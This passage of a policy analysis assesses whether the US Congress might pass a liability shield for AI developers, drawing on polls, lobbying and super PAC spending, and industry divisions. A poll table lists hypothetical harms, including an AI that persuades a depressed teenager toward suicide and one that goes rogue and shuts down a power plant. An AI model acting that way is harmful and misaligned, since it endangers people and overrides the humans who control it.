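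The pending federal bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, so few will get a vote on their own. The most likely way to pass the others is to attach them to the annual defence bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to use that bill to exempt AI companies from some competition law. Such an exemption could let rivals cooperate on safety without being accused of collusion, but it would not stop an injured person from suing them.

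Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and no liability shield for AI developers appears to have been added. One could be added quickly, as the PREP Act was in 2005.

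## What polls, political spending and forecasts show

Most Americans say they want to be able to sue AI companies, but Congress may still pass a liability shield. The most direct evidence on public opinion is the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025), which the Bullfinch Group conducted for Demand Progress, a campaign group. The survey asked 1,700 registered voters in September 2025 to choose between two statements about liability.

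The first statement was that people hurt by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations from AI systems" should be able to hold developers or deployers "liable for damages", and 62% chose it. The second was that Congress should shield AI companies from liability when their services cause "unintended harm", such as by helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon, and 20% chose it. The other 18% were unsure. The published results do not include a breakdown by party.

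The second statement pairs liability protection with a frightening example and gives no argument for the protection. The survey had also just asked whether AI could be used to develop such weapons. Both choices probably raised the 62% figure. But the example fairly represents Illinois SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for that kind of harm. Demand Progress later quoted the result in a statement criticising Ted Cruz, the Senate's main advocate of preemption (Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*).

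Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 people about particular kinds of harm in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. They used a national sample and large samples in six states. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harm to children, with strong support from both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone also asked when companies should face "major financial fines or penalties".

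| What the AI system does | National support for penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Judging by these numbers, a shield for errors in professional work, like the one in the RISE Act, would meet less resistance than a shield for catastrophes. But fines go to the government, so someone could support them and still not want victims to sue. The scenarios also leave out whether the company had been careful, and protection under most of the bills depends on that.

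Opinion on preemption is less lopsided. In the same survey, 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which each person heard about one candidate, whose party and position were chosen at random. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states, even among Republican voters, but not in other states. Supporting liability for AI companies over harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Toscano and Stone advise skepticism about people's claims that they would change their vote.

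### How much the wording matters

Advocacy groups paid for most of the polls closest to this subject. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* included a statement by the child-safety group's founder urging Congress to drop the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws. In February 2026, Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* asked 1,000 voters whether "Big Tech" should be held accountable, after telling them that Meta and Google were accused of addicting children despite "knowing it led to lifelong health conditions". Few people seem likely to disagree after that introduction. A question about "frivolous lawsuits" against companies that had passed a federal safety test would probably push answers the other way.

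Support for regulation seems to persist after people hear arguments against it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. However, those proposals are not the same as a right to sue.

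Polls without an advocacy sponsor also find a wary public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, most agreed that AI needs regulation, but respondents split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate with other countries. Voters could divide in the same way over liability once a real bill offered protection in return for audits or a compensation fund, a trade that neither of the two liability surveys tested.

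### Why a large majority can lose

Legislators worry less about how many voters disagree with them than about how many would change their vote over it. If a district's 300,000 voters divided as they did in the Demand Progress poll, 186,000 would want to keep the right to sue and 60,000 would want a shield. Suppose one in 200 of the first group (930 people) and one in 20 of the second (3,000 people) would switch votes over the issue. A legislator who sided with the minority and voted for the shield would then come out about 2,000 votes ahead.

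Gun makers had that kind of minority behind them in 2005. AI developers don't seem to, since only 8% of the voters in Toscano and Stone's survey called AI exciting, while 71% called it concerning or a big threat. Developers can hope instead that hardly anyone notices a liability shield. Few voters could have noticed the PREP Act's late addition to a defence spending bill. Public opinion matters even less when judges decide, as the Supreme Court did over Roundup's warnings despite wide public support for tighter limits on pesticides.

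If public attention led one in 20 of the majority in the example to switch votes, the legislator would lose 9,300 votes and gain 3,000. Something similar may have happened in Illinois, where the sponsor of SB 3444 backed away from the bill's immunity provision after heavy criticism.

Voters have also acted on AI when it affects them directly. In November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A data centre has a known location and neighbours, but a liability clause affects no identifiable person until somebody is hurt. Its opponents therefore need an identifiable victim, or a separate vote that they can use in an advertisement.

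### What the companies spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money went towards lobbying on liability.

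They spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The main super PACs belong to two rival networks.

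| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

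Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40% of it on this race. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of AI regulation who had campaigned on AI safety. The spending may still have frightened other legislators.

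The networks' win rates overstate their influence. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed when CNBC reported on it, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. But a committee can build such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026) checked this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the AI networks copied. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

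In November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost.

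Candidates mostly won or lost with their party, which limits what those defeats show. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, including in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and they will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Public First's side won a Colorado seat when a Democrat beat the Republican it opposed, but in Alabama a Republican it had supported in the primary lost. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. The two networks also did not fight mainly over lawsuits, so the results are only indirect evidence about a liability shield.

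The AI industry's political spending may have drawn attention its donors did not want. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. That hurts an industry that wants a few pages added to a defence bill without much notice. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

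### An industry divided

Nuclear suppliers, vaccine makers and gun makers each went to Congress with roughly one request, but AI developers are divided. Anthropic opposed the immunity in SB 3444 while OpenAI was testifying for the bill, and people connected to the two companies then funded opposite sides of the same primary. By late June, groups that favoured more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and those that favoured fewer had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was therefore wrong, at least about these elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

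The split weakens the case for a shield because legislators can cite a leading developer that says it does not need one. An opponent of shields might reasonably doubt that the split will last, since the two companies ended up supporting the same Illinois safety law and face many of the same legal risks. A large verdict against Anthropic would test its position.

### Who would fight a shield

Trial lawyers have the most direct financial interest in opposing a liability shield. They probably earn little from AI cases so far compared with cases over drugs or social media, which gives developers a reason to ask for protection soon. But many law firms have already learned from the social-media cases how to argue that software is badly designed, so developers would face more experienced opponents than internet platforms did in 1996.

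State attorneys general are unusual opponents because they come from both parties and have their own powers to defend. Many objected to the 2025 ban on state AI laws, and several have sued OpenAI. But their interests only partly match those of victims. A bill that blocked private lawsuits but let attorneys general keep suing would give them less reason to oppose it.

Child-safety groups have the firmest public support, and legislators find it hard to ignore parents who have lost a child. A shield that excluded harm to children might satisfy some of these groups while still protecting developers from liability for attacks on infrastructure or terrorists' misuse of a model. Unions helped stop the employers' Covid-19 shield in 2020 and opposed the Great American AI Act in June. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband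 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

These groups can work together against a broad bill because each dislikes something in it. Developers have the best chance of dividing them with a narrow bill that doesn't affect most of them. Voters are also least likely to notice that kind of bill.

### Forecasts without numbers

In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Great American AI Act the "best chance yet" for significant federal action, but listed opponents from industry, civil society and labour. In September, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but did not expect them to move quickly. After the midterms, Smith thought the elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the differences between state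 laws.

Such statements are hard to check afterwards because they give no odds. A 10% chance is the "best yet" if the previous one was 5%, and "could" is consistent with almost any result. The statements also concern federal AI law in general. A law that preempts state AI rules would not necessarily block ordinary injury claims, so a forecast of preemption is not a forecast of immunity. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a preemption law within two years is 40% and a quarter of the likely versions would also block those claims, the chance of a shield by that route is 10%.

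A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, would give a numerical estimate of the chance of preemption, but its rules would have to specify whether a law that preserved injury claims counts. Low prices in such markets are also unreliable. If a contract costs 97 cents and pays $1 in a year if no law passes, a buyer who is certain of winning earns about 3%, perhaps less than a savings account pays. Traders therefore have little reason to correct the implied 3% chance of a law, even if they think the true chance is close to zero. A single buyer can also move the price when few people trade.

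Shares are traded far more heavily, and Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology stocks in the days after the midterms. Investors may have expected stricter AI laws from a Democratic Congress, but they also had to consider opposition to data centres and the companies' future profits. Nobody can tell how much of the fall, if any, came from the prospect of more lawsuits.
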